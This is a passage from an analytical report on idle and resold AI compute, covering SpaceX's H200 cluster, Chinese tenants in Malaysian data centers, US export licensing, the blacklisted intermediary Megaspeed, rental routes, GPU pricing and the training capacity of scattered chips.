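AI startups are another source of idle compute. Many signed long, expensive contracts when chips were scarce, and they pay for the servers whether or not they are training a model. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes what brokers told The Information in early December about a small but growing resale market for these servers, which are already installed and powered. One well-known startup is reselling compute even though it earns tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business. The evidence is still a handful of conversations with brokers, none of which gives a total.

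Parekh quotes a JPMorgan estimate from June 2026 that shipments of new AI chips will rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. This new supply will add to the pressure on owners of older chips to find tenants before the newer ones arrive.

Other evidence suggests that compute was still scarce. B300 rents in Liquid Compute's own index had fallen 7% since the end of October but were still 58% higher than a year before, and buyers were waiting months for new chips. The unsold servers therefore seem to be ones whose owners could not find a customer at October's prices. Those owners can probably rent them out by charging less, which many Chinese centers with unpopular chips cannot do.

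### Anthropic's 50,000 chips

The only large figure for this excess capacity concerns SpaceX, which rents out chips in the AI data centers it owns around Memphis. In a note to institutional clients on November 24, SemiAnalysis wrote that Anthropic would not renew its lease on a SpaceX cluster of about 50,000 H200s, an Nvidia chip with the same rated speed as the H100 but more memory. SemiAnalysis also reported cuts of 20% to 35% in SpaceX's prices for small clusters of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

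钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* gives the fullest account of the SemiAnalysis client note and presents Anthropic's decision not to renew its H200 lease as one of the note's findings. *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026), from the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, reports the decision as market talk. Both articles and Parekh rely on the same note, so their agreement adds little confirmation. The claim is plausible because it is specific and SemiAnalysis follows this market closely, but it still comes from a single source.

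Even if the note is right, the chips were not idle in November. SpaceX is offering them to new tenants for delivery in early 2027, which suggests that Anthropic keeps them until about then. They will be idle only if SpaceX fails to find a new tenant in time, and it is asking about 23% less than the market rate to avoid that. According to Parekh, either side can end SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic, Google and other customers on 90 days' notice. A landlord with such terms can lose a tenant for tens of thousands of chips within a quarter.

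Anthropic's departure is weak evidence of falling demand. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company's stock market filing lists about $800 billion in contracts for Google's and Nvidia's chips. By comparison, renting 50,000 H200s for a year at SpaceX's new asking price would cost about $2.2 billion. Anthropic may be giving up older chips because it has so much new hardware on order. If so, large blocks of usable chips will become available regularly as the biggest developers upgrade, even in years when compute is scarce.

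### Johor and its Chinese tenants

Southeast Asia has the largest concentration of capacity built for customers who may now have to leave. The United States has barred Chinese companies from importing its most advanced chips since 2022, but until November 2026 they could generally rent the same chips abroad. Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports that four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur in March 2025 with 60 hard drives of data in their suitcases. Their employer had rented about 300 servers in a Malaysian data center, which would contain about 2,400 chips at eight per server. Chinese companies later stopped flying engineers there and worked over the internet instead.

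According to Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026), many Chinese customers of overseas data centers trained their models there and ran the finished models at home, where weaker chips would do. In the arrangement it describes, the data center bought and kept the chips while the customer only submitted jobs, so the chips stay behind when the customer leaves. Unlike many of the chips in China's underused centers, these were chosen by the customer for training large models.

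Johor received much of this business. Its live capacity grew from 10 megawatts in 2021 to 900 in 2025, according to 虎嗅网. Contracted capacity rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300 by mid-2026, according to Structure Research figures cited by Caijing. The gap of about 1,400 megawatts is mostly halls that customers had signed for but developers had not finished, although some will have opened since 2025. 刘 puts total investment in Johor's computing at $49 billion, a third of it with Chinese backing.

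National figures for Malaysia are larger still, but they include more planned capacity. Johari Ghani, the investment minister, said in November that the country's 117 data centers had a total maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. Everlyn and colleagues count about 15,000 megawatts in all of Asia-Pacific outside China, so most of the minister's total cannot yet exist. Stan, citing the Financial Times, describes the 117 as approved projects, which fits the regional count better. Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026) reports that Malaysia approved data center investments worth 385.7 billion ringgit ($92.1 billion) between 2021 and mid-2026, but this figure also counts approvals rather than completed buildings.

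Tenants are seldom public, so it is uncertain how much of this capacity Chinese companies use. In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026), the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of live capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has links to China, based on known owners and tenants. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63%. She puts the share above 45% in both Malaysia and Thailand. The gap between 32% and 63% shows how little outsiders can learn about who uses a data center, even in a region that investors and American officials watch closely.

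Estimates of the compute involved are rougher but broadly consistent. 虎嗅网 reports that Chinese companies could use about a million H100-equivalents abroad, roughly 75% of them in Southeast Asia. At the 1.2 kilowatts per chip implied by Scher and Thiergart's estimate, a million H100s would draw about 1,200 megawatts. Everlyn and colleagues expect overseas leasing by China's largest cloud companies to double between 2026 and 2029 to nearly 4,000 megawatts, which implies nearly 2,000 in 2026. Some of that space holds ordinary servers, which could account for the difference.

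No comparable figure shows how full Johor's data centers are now. The 900 megawatts of live capacity probably refers to halls that developers have finished and connected to power, and it does not measure how many chips are inside or how busy they are. Some halls also run social media and online shopping services, which need few AI chips and are less at risk from American rules.

### Whether the US rule emptied any servers

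On November 19, 2026, a US rule took effect that requires data center operators abroad to have a license before renting large amounts of advanced compute to Chinese companies. Jain's remarks about excess capacity came within a week. SemiAnalysis expected the rule to increase the supply of chips in the United States as sellers redirected them from Asia. The rule has clearly led some operators to look for new customers, but whether it has left servers idle is less certain.

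The rule did not start the slide in rents, since B300 rents on Ornn's index peaked in mid-October, about a month before the rule took effect. Fear of the rule may at first have pushed demand up. On November 12, Reuters reported that Chinese companies were trying to secure Nvidia capacity overseas before Washington tightened its policy. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) notes that the story came from three unnamed people. The rule also allows a 90-day transition, so many Chinese tenants could stay until about mid-February 2027.

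The clearest case of a lost customer is Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, which reportedly gave up a $150 million lease on B300 chips in Indonesia. At late-November rents, that sum would pay for about 2,400 chips for one year, or 800 for three. 虎嗅网 describes the lease as planned, so the chips may not have been installed when Moonshot withdrew. Moonshot had also looked for Nvidia capacity in Europe, mainly to run models but also to train them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. Some displaced customers may therefore try other countries, although the licensing rule applies to data centers there too.

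The American measures may produce more empty halls than idle chips. The same package requires a license to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. An industry insider told Yicai Global that Nvidia has told partners, including the server makers Dell and Supermicro, that it will temporarily suspend server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries. A hall due to open in 2027 would then have power and cooling but no servers. Mustaffa's source expects that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen".

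Blacklisting a company could leave its installed chips idle. On November 24, the US government added the Singapore company Megaspeed and six related companies to its trade blacklist over the risk that they would divert advanced hardware to unauthorized users. Malaysia told its data centers not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. If any of them has chips in a Malaysian data center, it would have to move them, sell them or leave them switched off, and officials would have good reason to find out which.

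### How much there is, compared with China

China's documented idle capacity is much larger than anything reported elsewhere. The unused card-hours in its AI centers in 2025 equal about 274,000 cards running all year. The SpaceX cluster has 18% as many chips and is the only documented block outside China with a chip count of that order.

| Capacity | Reported size | Are chips there? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
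| Chinese AI centers in 2025 | Unused time equal to about 274,000 cards | Yes | CAICT data quoted in the press |
| SpaceX's H200 cluster | About 50,000 chips, on offer for early 2027 | Yes | One note to clients |
| Asian neoclouds with Chinese customers | No total | Some, with others perhaps on order | One exchange operator |
| AI startups' spare servers | No total | Yes | Unnamed brokers |
| Amazon racks without power | No total | Yes, but switched off | An allegation |
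| Johor halls under contract but not live | About 1,400 megawatts | Mostly no | The gap between two estimates |

The SpaceX block is more important than its size suggests. China's unused hours are probably spread across hundreds of sites and many brands of chip, while these 50,000 chips form one cluster of a type that most AI engineers can use. A single tenant could train a large model on them. The cluster is still only half as fast as the threshold at which the revoked US executive order would have required a report. SpaceX is also a listed American company whose large tenants attract press coverage, so a secret customer of that size seems very unlikely. The neoclouds that Jain describes are smaller and less visible, and brokers already handle their capacity without naming the buyer or the seller.

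More capacity could go idle in Southeast Asia than has been documented. If Chinese companies lost access to all the compute they could use there, about 750,000 H100-equivalents would need new users. That is nearly three times China's unused total for 2025, assuming every unused Chinese card is as fast as an H100. The 750,000 figure is an upper limit because some landlords will get licenses, small rentals remain legal without one, and customers elsewhere will take many of the chips. But if even a tenth of that capacity went unrented, 75,000 H100-equivalents would sit idle, more than Anthropic is giving up.

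Chinese companies that return home may fill some of China's underused data centers. They would lose performance, since Garcia Herrero puts two leading Chinese chips, Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590, at 55% to 75% below the H100. Idle capacity could therefore shrink in China and grow in Southeast Asia, where the chips are better suited to training.

American cloud companies are the obvious replacements for Chinese tenants, but President Trump announced in November that the government would restrict them from building data centers overseas. Kenanga, a Malaysian research firm cited by Xinhua, estimates that the restrictions could affect about 10% of Malaysia's planned capacity and does not expect their effects to become clearer until 2027. The trade truce between Washington and Beijing expires on January 10, about five weeks before the transition period for Chinese tenants ends,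 and a new agreement could change the rules.

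## How unused capacity is rented, resold and priced

An owner with unused chips can rent them out or sell them, either directly or through intermediaries. The more intermediaries there are, the less likely it is that anyone knows both which chips are being used and who is using them. Xie Rendong, a manager at Tencent Financial Cloud, told the Shanghai conference where Zheng Zheng spoke that compute rentals in China grew 62% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. Xie expects rented compute to rise from 5% of supply to 30% within three years, Yicai Global reports. Tencent rents out compute, so the forecast may be optimistic.

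### Six routes from owner to user

Direct rental from a cloud provider or neocloud leaves the best records. The customer opens an account and pays by the hour or signs a longer contract. The provider has payment details, login addresses and a count of chip-hours, but the account holder may be a shell company. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new US licensing rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters, which gives providers more reason to find out who is behind the account.

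A tenant can also sublet, as some AI startups have done, according to brokers who spoke to The Information. The tenant creates logins on some of its servers for a second company and bills that company directly. The provider still has one customer, who pays the same amount as before. It might notice that the chips are busier, but that would also happen if the tenant had started a new project. A provider can ban subletting in its contract, but it still has to detect violations.

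Some brokers introduce a buyer to a seller for a fee, and the two then sign a contract and know each other's names. Others rent a block of chips and resell it, so only the broker's name appears in the owner's paperwork. Online marketplaces automate the same business. An owner lists a machine, a customer rents it through the website, and the marketplace keeps the account and payment records. The owner may see only that a job is running. A customer who spreads an order across several marketplaces will look small to each one.

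Decentralized networks pool chips from many unrelated owners. Software matches each job to a machine and pays its owner, often in cryptocurrency, and there may be no company that keeps customer records. A public ledger may record the payments permanently, but it lists wallet addresses rather than names. Most of these machines communicate over ordinary internet connections, so they are a poor substitute for a cluster.

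When an owner sells used servers, the rental records end. The seller has an invoice and perhaps a list of serial numbers, and customs officials have a declaration if the servers cross a border legally. After a second or third resale, an investigator would need every seller's cooperation to trace the servers. Servers can also be smuggled in bulk. Prosecutors have charged a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. At eight chips each, those servers would hold about 7,300 chips.

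A sale of chips after a default probably has better paperwork than an ordinary used sale, because the loan agreement should identify the chips and a court or liquidator may have to approve the sale. But the lender wants its money back quickly and has little reason to ask what the buyer plans to do with them. Few neoclouds are known to have defaulted, so this is mostly a guess based on how lenders handle other equipment.

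| Route | Who owns the chips | Who knows the user | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cloud rental | Provider, or a company that leases to it | Provider, as far as it checks | Contract, invoices, usage logs |
| Subletting | The original provider | The tenant | Provider's invoice to the tenant, plus a private sublease |
| Broker or marketplace | The original owner | Broker or marketplace, sometimes the owner | Broker's contracts or marketplace accounts |
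| Decentralized network | Many separate owners | Possibly nobody | Payments between wallet addresses |
| Sale of used servers | The buyer | The buyer | Invoice, serial numbers, customs forms |
| Sale after default | Lender, then the buyer | The buyer | Loan and court papers, then an invoice |

### Megaspeed, a suspected intermediary

Megaspeed, the Singapore company that the United States blacklisted in November 2026, is the best-known suspected intermediary. It describes itself as an Nvidia cloud partner and offers H100 and newer GB200 systems for rent, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect that some of its hardware reached China.

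A supplier could have learned little from the company register about who ran Megaspeed. Its sole owner is Swiftdata, another Singapore company, and the filings list the same two Singapore citizens as the only officers of both. According to media accounts cited by AsiaOne, Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, left as managing director in November 2023. But The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that American agencies say she was chief executive when they interviewed her in June 2025. Singapore's government has also called her one of the company's key controllers.

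Megaspeed's accounts are unusual, but they do not show whether many of its chips went unrented. Its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its 2024 revenue was $294 million. At $2.74 an hour, a typical H100 rent in October 2026, that revenue equals a full year's rent on about 12,000 chips. If a chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, $3 billion would buy 75,000. The difference could mean that many chips were not earning rent, but it could also mean that they arrived late in the year or that much of the $3 billion was not chips. Megaspeed spent less than $1 million in cash on investments that year, so it probably obtained most of its assets on credit, through leases or with customers' money.

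The official record on Megaspeed consists mostly of investigations. The US Commerce Department opened one in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's site. The US Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation. Singapore's police investigated Alice Huang over suspected false declarations about server purchases. They found insufficient evidence that she had committed offenses, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

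Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the blacklisting rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any occurred. In practice, the blacklisting still cuts those listed off from American technology, because officials will deny license applications by default.

*Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026) quotes an unnamed senior Indonesian official who said that police searched the subsidiary earlier in the year at the FBI's request and found server racks that looked as if they had never been unpacked, but no GPUs. The official alleged that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware probably went to Indonesia and that investigators believe much of it then went to China, possibly by private jet. The empty racks are evidence that chips were not installed at that site, but much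 weaker evidence of where the chips went, because Megaspeed also rents space elsewhere.

Bloomberg reported on November 28 that two Chinese companies had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. If so, restricted chips reached China, but Huang's link to the data center does not by itself show that Megaspeed supplied them.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with all applicable laws, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). It is examining its own export practices, as reported in The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026), and has announced an audit to account for all its restricted GPUs. If outsiders could match serial numbers in that audit to Nvidia's sales records, they could learn whether the chips are where Megaspeed says they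 are, but not who had used them remotely.

### China's plan to sell surplus compute

Reuters reported in July 2025 that China's industry ministry and the state telecom companies China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom were planning a national cloud service that would act as a middleman, selling data centers' unused capacity. The ministry aims to connect public computing facilities nationwide in a standardized way by 2028, according to TechRadar's *Like with EVs, China could flood its domestic market*.

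Customers would order compute from the service instead of from a particular center. They would say how much processing power and network capacity they needed, and the service would find machines for them. "Everything will be handed over to our cloud," said Chen Yili of CAICT, meaning that the central service would organize and schedule the work. To do that, it would need an up-to-date list of free machines at every center, a fast connection to each center and a way to measure each customer's use.

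Software is a serious obstacle because Huawei's chips use CANN instead of Nvidia's CUDA, so a scheduler cannot simply substitute idle Huawei chips when Nvidia ones are short. Chen wants customers not to have to think about chips at all. However, Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* suggests that the ministry may have to let them choose their hardware, which would help fill Nvidia clusters but might do little for Huawei ones.

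Chen's approach is more realistic for inference. The service could keep a version of a popular model for each brand of chip and send each question to whichever machines were free. The customer would pay for answers and wouldn't need to know which chip produced them. Yuan Zhonghua, who heads an alumni association at Shanghai Jiao Tong University's business school, recommended something similar at the November conference: "Sell results, not resources." A company training its own model with its own code would still have to choose a chip.

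By late 2026 Beijing seemed to have made more progress on counting compute than on selling it. Its monitoring platform already reached every province, but the Economic Daily was still calling for a single dispatch system. Zheng's complaint about the lack of off-peak prices also suggests that there is no working national market yet, since cheap night-time hours would be one of the easiest things to sell on it.

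### Whether central scheduling makes compute visible

Central scheduling would make compute more visible to whoever runs the scheduler, who would know each job's customer account, data center, number of chips and hours used. Whoever runs the data center might know less about the customers than they do now. A city that rents directly to a company has to sign a contract with it, but if the jobs come through a national service, the city may know only that the service is paying.

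The operator would also see only the work that passes through its system. A city that wanted to hide a tenant could list the tenant's chips as busy or broken, and the scheduler would send them no jobs. To catch this, officials would have to compare the center's declared availability with its electricity use or with activity logs from the chips. In the example city, 480 chips run free trials and test jobs, so even an honest operator might struggle to say how many were available.

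Foreign governments would still depend on Beijing to share what it knows. If China and the United States ever agreed to verify each other's AI training, China could show inspectors the service's records, but the inspectors would also want to know how much compute the service does not handle.

### Vouchers and local markets

Compute vouchers subsidize the customer instead of the builder. A local government gives a company credit to spend at approved computing centers, and either pays the center directly or refunds part of the bill. Suppose the example city charges 10 yuan per card-hour and its vouchers cover 60%. A local startup pays 4 yuan, and the city pays the other 6 to a company it owns. The center's paid hours go up, but the city and its company together take in only 4 yuan per card-hour.

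Some vouchers cover the whole price. A new data center in Zhengzhou, Henan's capital, is reportedly giving free vouchers to local technology companies, according to *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?*, a Sixth Tone commentary on reusing idle sites. Vouchers may be the cheapest way for a small Chinese company to get compute, but they are a poor way to get it secretly. Applicants usually have to give the local government their name and evidence that they qualify, and auditors have a reason to check where public money went.

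Local trading platforms bring many sellers together. A center lists its chips and a price, a buyer places an order, and the platform may handle payment and measure what the buyer used. A platform that sells compute by the card-hour also has to specify the chip, the network and the software. The data company SMM took a step toward such specifications at the Shanghai conference by launching an index of rental prices for different GPU models.

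A platform's operator would have records of the buyer and seller in each trade, but probably only for its own region. If the buyer is a broker, the operator may know no more about the final user than the city does.

### How cheap idle compute can be

Once an owner has paid for a chip, renting it out is worthwhile at any price above the extra cost of running it, regardless of the purchase price. For an H100, most of that extra cost is electricity.

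The chip itself draws up to 0.7 kilowatts. With its share of the server, network and cooling, the total is about 1.4 kilowatts. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, an hour of use costs:

1.4 kW × $0.10 = $0.14

This slightly overstates the extra cost, because a server that is switched on but idle also uses electricity. Power is cheaper in much of China. The prices given by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute work out at roughly $0.03 per kilowatt-hour in the west and $0.06 in the east, at about 7.1 yuan to the dollar.

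Staff, repairs, network lines and the building cost money too. The thousand-chip western center that Guancha described costs 30 million yuan a year to run, or about 3.4 yuan ($0.48) per chip per hour. The city has to pay most of that whether or not it finds a tenant, so it can rent out chips for less than $0.48 an hour and still reduce its losses.

| Cost or price | Per chip-hour |
|---|---|
| Electricity at 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour | $0.04 |
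| Electricity at 0.43 yuan | $0.08 |
| Electricity at $0.10 | $0.14 |
| All running costs of the western center, spread over every hour | $0.48 |
| The same costs if customers pay for only a quarter of the hours | $1.93 |
| H100 transaction index, October 2026 | $2.74 |

The price of $2.74 an hour for an H100 comes from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) and reflects completed rentals from neoclouds. It is almost 20 times the hourly cost of electricity, assuming $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. In principle, an owner could cut the rent by 90% and still cover the electric bill.

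Suppose the example city's 720 unpaid chips are H100s and the broker wants all of them for 90 days. That is about 1.56 million card-hours, which would cost $4.3 million at the index price. If the broker offered $0.50 an hour, the city would receive about $780,000 and spend about $220,000 on electricity. It would end up with $560,000 more than if the chips had stayed idle.

But the city would be foolish to accept $0.50 if other customers would pay $2.74. Very low prices are likely only where an owner has no better offer, and in 2026 an owner of well-connected H100s usually had one. The chips most likely to rent for little more than the cost of electricity are the ones that few people want. They may not be cheap for the work they do. Imagine a domestic chip with a third of the H100's rated speed that, because of weak software, does half as much useful work as that speed implies. At $0.50 an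 hour, the equivalent of one H100-hour costs:

$0.50 ÷ (1/3 × 1/2) = $3.00

That is more than the H100 index, even before the customer pays engineers to adapt its code. The same chip could be a bargain for a customer whose software already runs well on it.

Low rents are also temporary. A new buyer has to recover the price of the chips, so nobody will build another center to sell compute at $0.50. The supply lasts until the machines wear out or the owner decides they are no longer worth powering. A client who mainly wants secrecy might pay more than the market price, so the owner's need for money could matter more for oversight than the low rent.

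### What chips rented for in 2026

Rents rose for most of 2026. The H100 index rose 4.6% over the 30 days to October 16, despite falling 1.8% in the final week. In November some sellers cut their prices sharply while several indexes still showed high rents.

| Chip and type of rental | Date in 2026 | Price per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| H100, completed neocloud rentals | October 16 | $2.74 |
| H100, advertised on-demand rates | October 12–18 | $3.53 (median) |
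| H200, SpaceX's asking price for a block of 50,000 | November, for delivery in 2027 | About $5 |
| B200, spot rentals on Ornn's index | Early December | $8.92, up from $6.38 three months earlier |
| Blackwell chips rented from SpaceX | November | About $11, down from $15.50 |

The SpaceX rent cut reported by Parekh is about 29%, but it may have been a correction to an unusually high price. Even the reduced rent was above Ornn's price for the B200, which is also a Blackwell chip, although SpaceX may have been offering a faster version.

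CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese financial news report from December 4, describes only a small, one-time dip in the on-demand market after the new US restrictions. It cites data from SemiAnalysis, Silicon Data and Ornn showing stable spot rents and no sign that demand has disappeared. At current rents, a cloud company can recover the cost of its chips in about nine months. A B200 rented continuously at $8.92 an hour earns about $58,600 in that time, before electricity and other costs.

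Ornn's 24% drop in B300 rents appears to conflict with the 40% rise in B200 rents over three months, partly because the two figures cover different dates. B200 rents could have risen by much more than 40% by mid-October and then fallen. If they had dropped 24% from their peak, as B300 rents did, the peak would have been about $11.70. B300 rents may also have fallen further than those of other chips because Asian neoclouds had bought B300s for Chinese customers they could no longer freely serve.

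Tenants had other reasons to give up chips. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that the price of AI tokens fell during 2026 while chip rents rose. A startup that rents chips and sells answers from a model was therefore paying more and earning less per token, and might have made more money by subletting some servers than by using them. Phillips attributes the fall in token prices to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and reports that companies' AI use surged even as growth in their spending slowed sharply.

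Lower token prices also give companies that only want a model's outputs less reason to rent chips, since they can buy those outputs from a provider without managing servers. Customers who still rent whole servers are more likely to be training models, running models that no provider offers, or trying to keep their work private. Regulators would probably be more interested in these customers than in the average token buyer.

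### Small clusters and large ones

One explanation for the mixed signals is that small clusters without fast links became cheaper while large, well-connected ones stayed scarce. This has some support. The SpaceX cuts that SemiAnalysis reported were for small clusters, and the dip CFi.CN described was in the on-demand market, where customers tend to rent fewer chips for shorter periods.

SpaceX's asking price for H200s may also include a premium for very large clusters. It was asking about $5 an hour per chip in a block of 50,000, almost twice the H100 index. Some of the difference is for the H200's extra memory, and prices changed between October and November.

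SpaceX's offer is also evidence against the theory, because the company was asking about 23% less than the market rate for that very large cluster. Small clusters can also have fast links, since eight H100s in one server are closely connected and a small group of servers can have a good network. Testing the theory would require comparing prices for the same chip on the same day in clusters of different sizes, with and without fast links. The published prices don't allow this comparison, so the theory is plausible but unproven.

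### Why the price indexes disagree

The two October H100 rental prices differ by 29%, but both could be right. The lower one comes from completed rentals and gives more weight to large deals. The higher one is the median of 36 advertised rates from 34 providers, logged before the week was over. EconoTimes notes that the two cannot be compared directly because they use different data and cover different periods.

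Weighting prices by the number of chips can have a large effect. In a hypothetical market, ten customers each rent eight chips at $3.50 per chip-hour, and an eleventh rents 2,000 at $2.60. The median deal is $3.50, but the average chip rents for $2.63 because the large deal includes 96% of the chips. A small startup should expect to pay close to the first figure and a big AI company close to the second.

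Price indexes also differ in what they include. An index of on-demand rentals will react to news within days, while one that includes year-long contracts will move slowly because many customers are still paying old prices. Some indexes reduce the effect of unusually high or low prices, which makes them steadier but could hide low prices from a few desperate sellers. Firms that run exchanges may see many deals, but only those made by their own customers.

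None of these indexes is a good guide to the price of the cheapest idle compute. The H100 index covers rentals from neoclouds, so it would miss a startup's private sublease, a voucher in Zhengzhou or a city's deal with a broker. The rental indexes also don't cover the price of used servers. If the example city rented out its 720 chips for $0.50 an hour, the published H100 price would probably not change.

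## What idle capacity could be used for

A tenant could use the example city's 720 idle chips for anything from answering customers' questions to training a new model. Most proposals for overseeing compute focus on training, and a simple formula gives the amount of training that a set of chips can do:

operations = chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds

Peak speed is a chip's rated number of operations per second. Parshall uses 989 trillion for an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, which is close to 10^15. The share of peak achieved is the model FLOPs utilization from the city example, where the tenant managed 20%. A well-run cluster can reach 40%, and at that level 1,000 H100s running for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) would perform:

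1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^24 operations

The same chips would take 289 days to perform 10^25 operations and almost eight years to perform 10^26, both of which are legal thresholds for training compute.

| H100s, at 40% of peak | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 720 | 402 days | 11 years |
| 1,000 | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 50,000 | 6 days | 58 days |

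The bottom row also applies to the H200 cluster that SpaceX is offering for 2027. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could halve all these times, because it doubles an H100's rated speed, but the developer has to make sure the lower precision doesn't damage the model.

The longest runs in the table are unrealistic because chips and training methods improve so quickly that a developer who starts later can overtake one who started early. Parshall calculates that, at recent rates of improvement and spending growth, no run longer than about four and a half months is worth starting. Reaching 10^26 operations in that time would take about 21,000 H100s. Reaching 10^25 would take about 2,100, a little over twice as many chips as the example city owns.

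### China's unused hours, discounted

Chinese AI centers left about 2.4 billion card-hours unused in 2025. If every card had been an H100 and all of them had belonged to one cluster, those hours would have yielded:

2,400,000,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.5 × 10^27 operations

That is enough for 35 training runs of 10^26 operations each. The real cards are slower, harder to program and spread over hundreds of sites, so the usable amount is much smaller.

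Two leading Chinese chips have 25% to 45% of an H100's performance, according to Garcia Herrero's figures, so a third is a reasonable guess for the average idle card. The loss from unfamiliar software is harder to estimate, and the table below uses an assumed loss of half the useful work.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a review of the field, is the best starting point for estimating how much effective compute is lost when training is spread across separate sites. In published experiments, going from one site to eight had the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, using 512 sites, roughly the number of AI centers China had in mid-2026, would divide it by about 3.4 (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5).

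| Assumption | Operations in a year |
|---|---|
| Every unused hour is on an H100, in one cluster | 3.5 × 10^27 |
| The cards are a third as fast | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| Poor software also halves the useful work | 5.8 × 10^26 |
| The cards are also spread over about 500 sites, all training one model | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| The customer gets only one average site | 1.2 × 10^24 |

The last discount, for scatter, is the largest. It cuts the compute available to a customer who can rent only one average site by a factor of 500, while weak chips, poor software and slow links together cut the total by a factor of about 20. The compute is therefore most useful to someone who can use many sites at once. The table's penalty for slow links may be too high. In Parshall's simulations, splitting a run added little to the compute it needed unless the sites were numerous, short of memory and poorly connected.

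A customer would not choose a site at random, though. Many servers are idle even in China's clusters of 10,000 or more chips. If 7,000 chips in one of these clusters were available for a year, and each did a sixth as much work as an H100, they could perform about 1.5 × 10^25 operations. That exceeds the combined capacity of a dozen average sites, and the customer would deal with only one landlord and one network.

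Even large Chinese data centers are small by world standards. In a November 2026 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's Ascend-based data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world.

### Training across separate sites

Training over the internet is far too slow if machines exchange updates after every batch of data, as they do in a single cluster. Epoch AI calculates that a model like DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter V3 would take 5,000 years to train this way on ordinary home connections.

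Researchers get around the problem by having sites exchange less data. In DiLoCo, a method from 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their changes, with only a small loss of quality. Later methods also compress the changes before sending them.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of the recent public runs, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 participants contributed at once, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. An earlier run, INTELLECT-1, trained a 10-billion-parameter model on up to 14 servers with eight H100s each.

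Pluralis-8B relied on much weaker hardware. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, report that 330 machines, most with consumer graphics chips, trained the 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. Each held only part of the model, so a participant did not need enough memory for all of it.

Two other experiments give some idea of how well the methods work in other settings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained across four American regions. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 16 separate Nvidia L40S chips, each with much less memory than an H100.

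| Run | Parameters | Hardware | Reported cost of separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14 servers | 18% of the time spent exchanging updates |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20 participants at once | 5.5% of the time spent exchanging updates |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 330 machines over the whole run | 37% less efficient than a central H100 cluster |
| Four-region test | 12 billion | Four regions | No loss of quality on standard tests |
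| L40S test | 2 billion | 16 single chips | Quality comparable to central training |

The percentages are not comparable. In Covenant-72B, participants computed for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds, so they spent 94.5% of the time computing. That figure doesn't account for any learning lost because copies of the model drifted apart between exchanges. The Pluralis-8B figure compares tokens processed per unit of computing power. It doesn't measure how much the model learned either, although the model ended up close to a centrally trained one.

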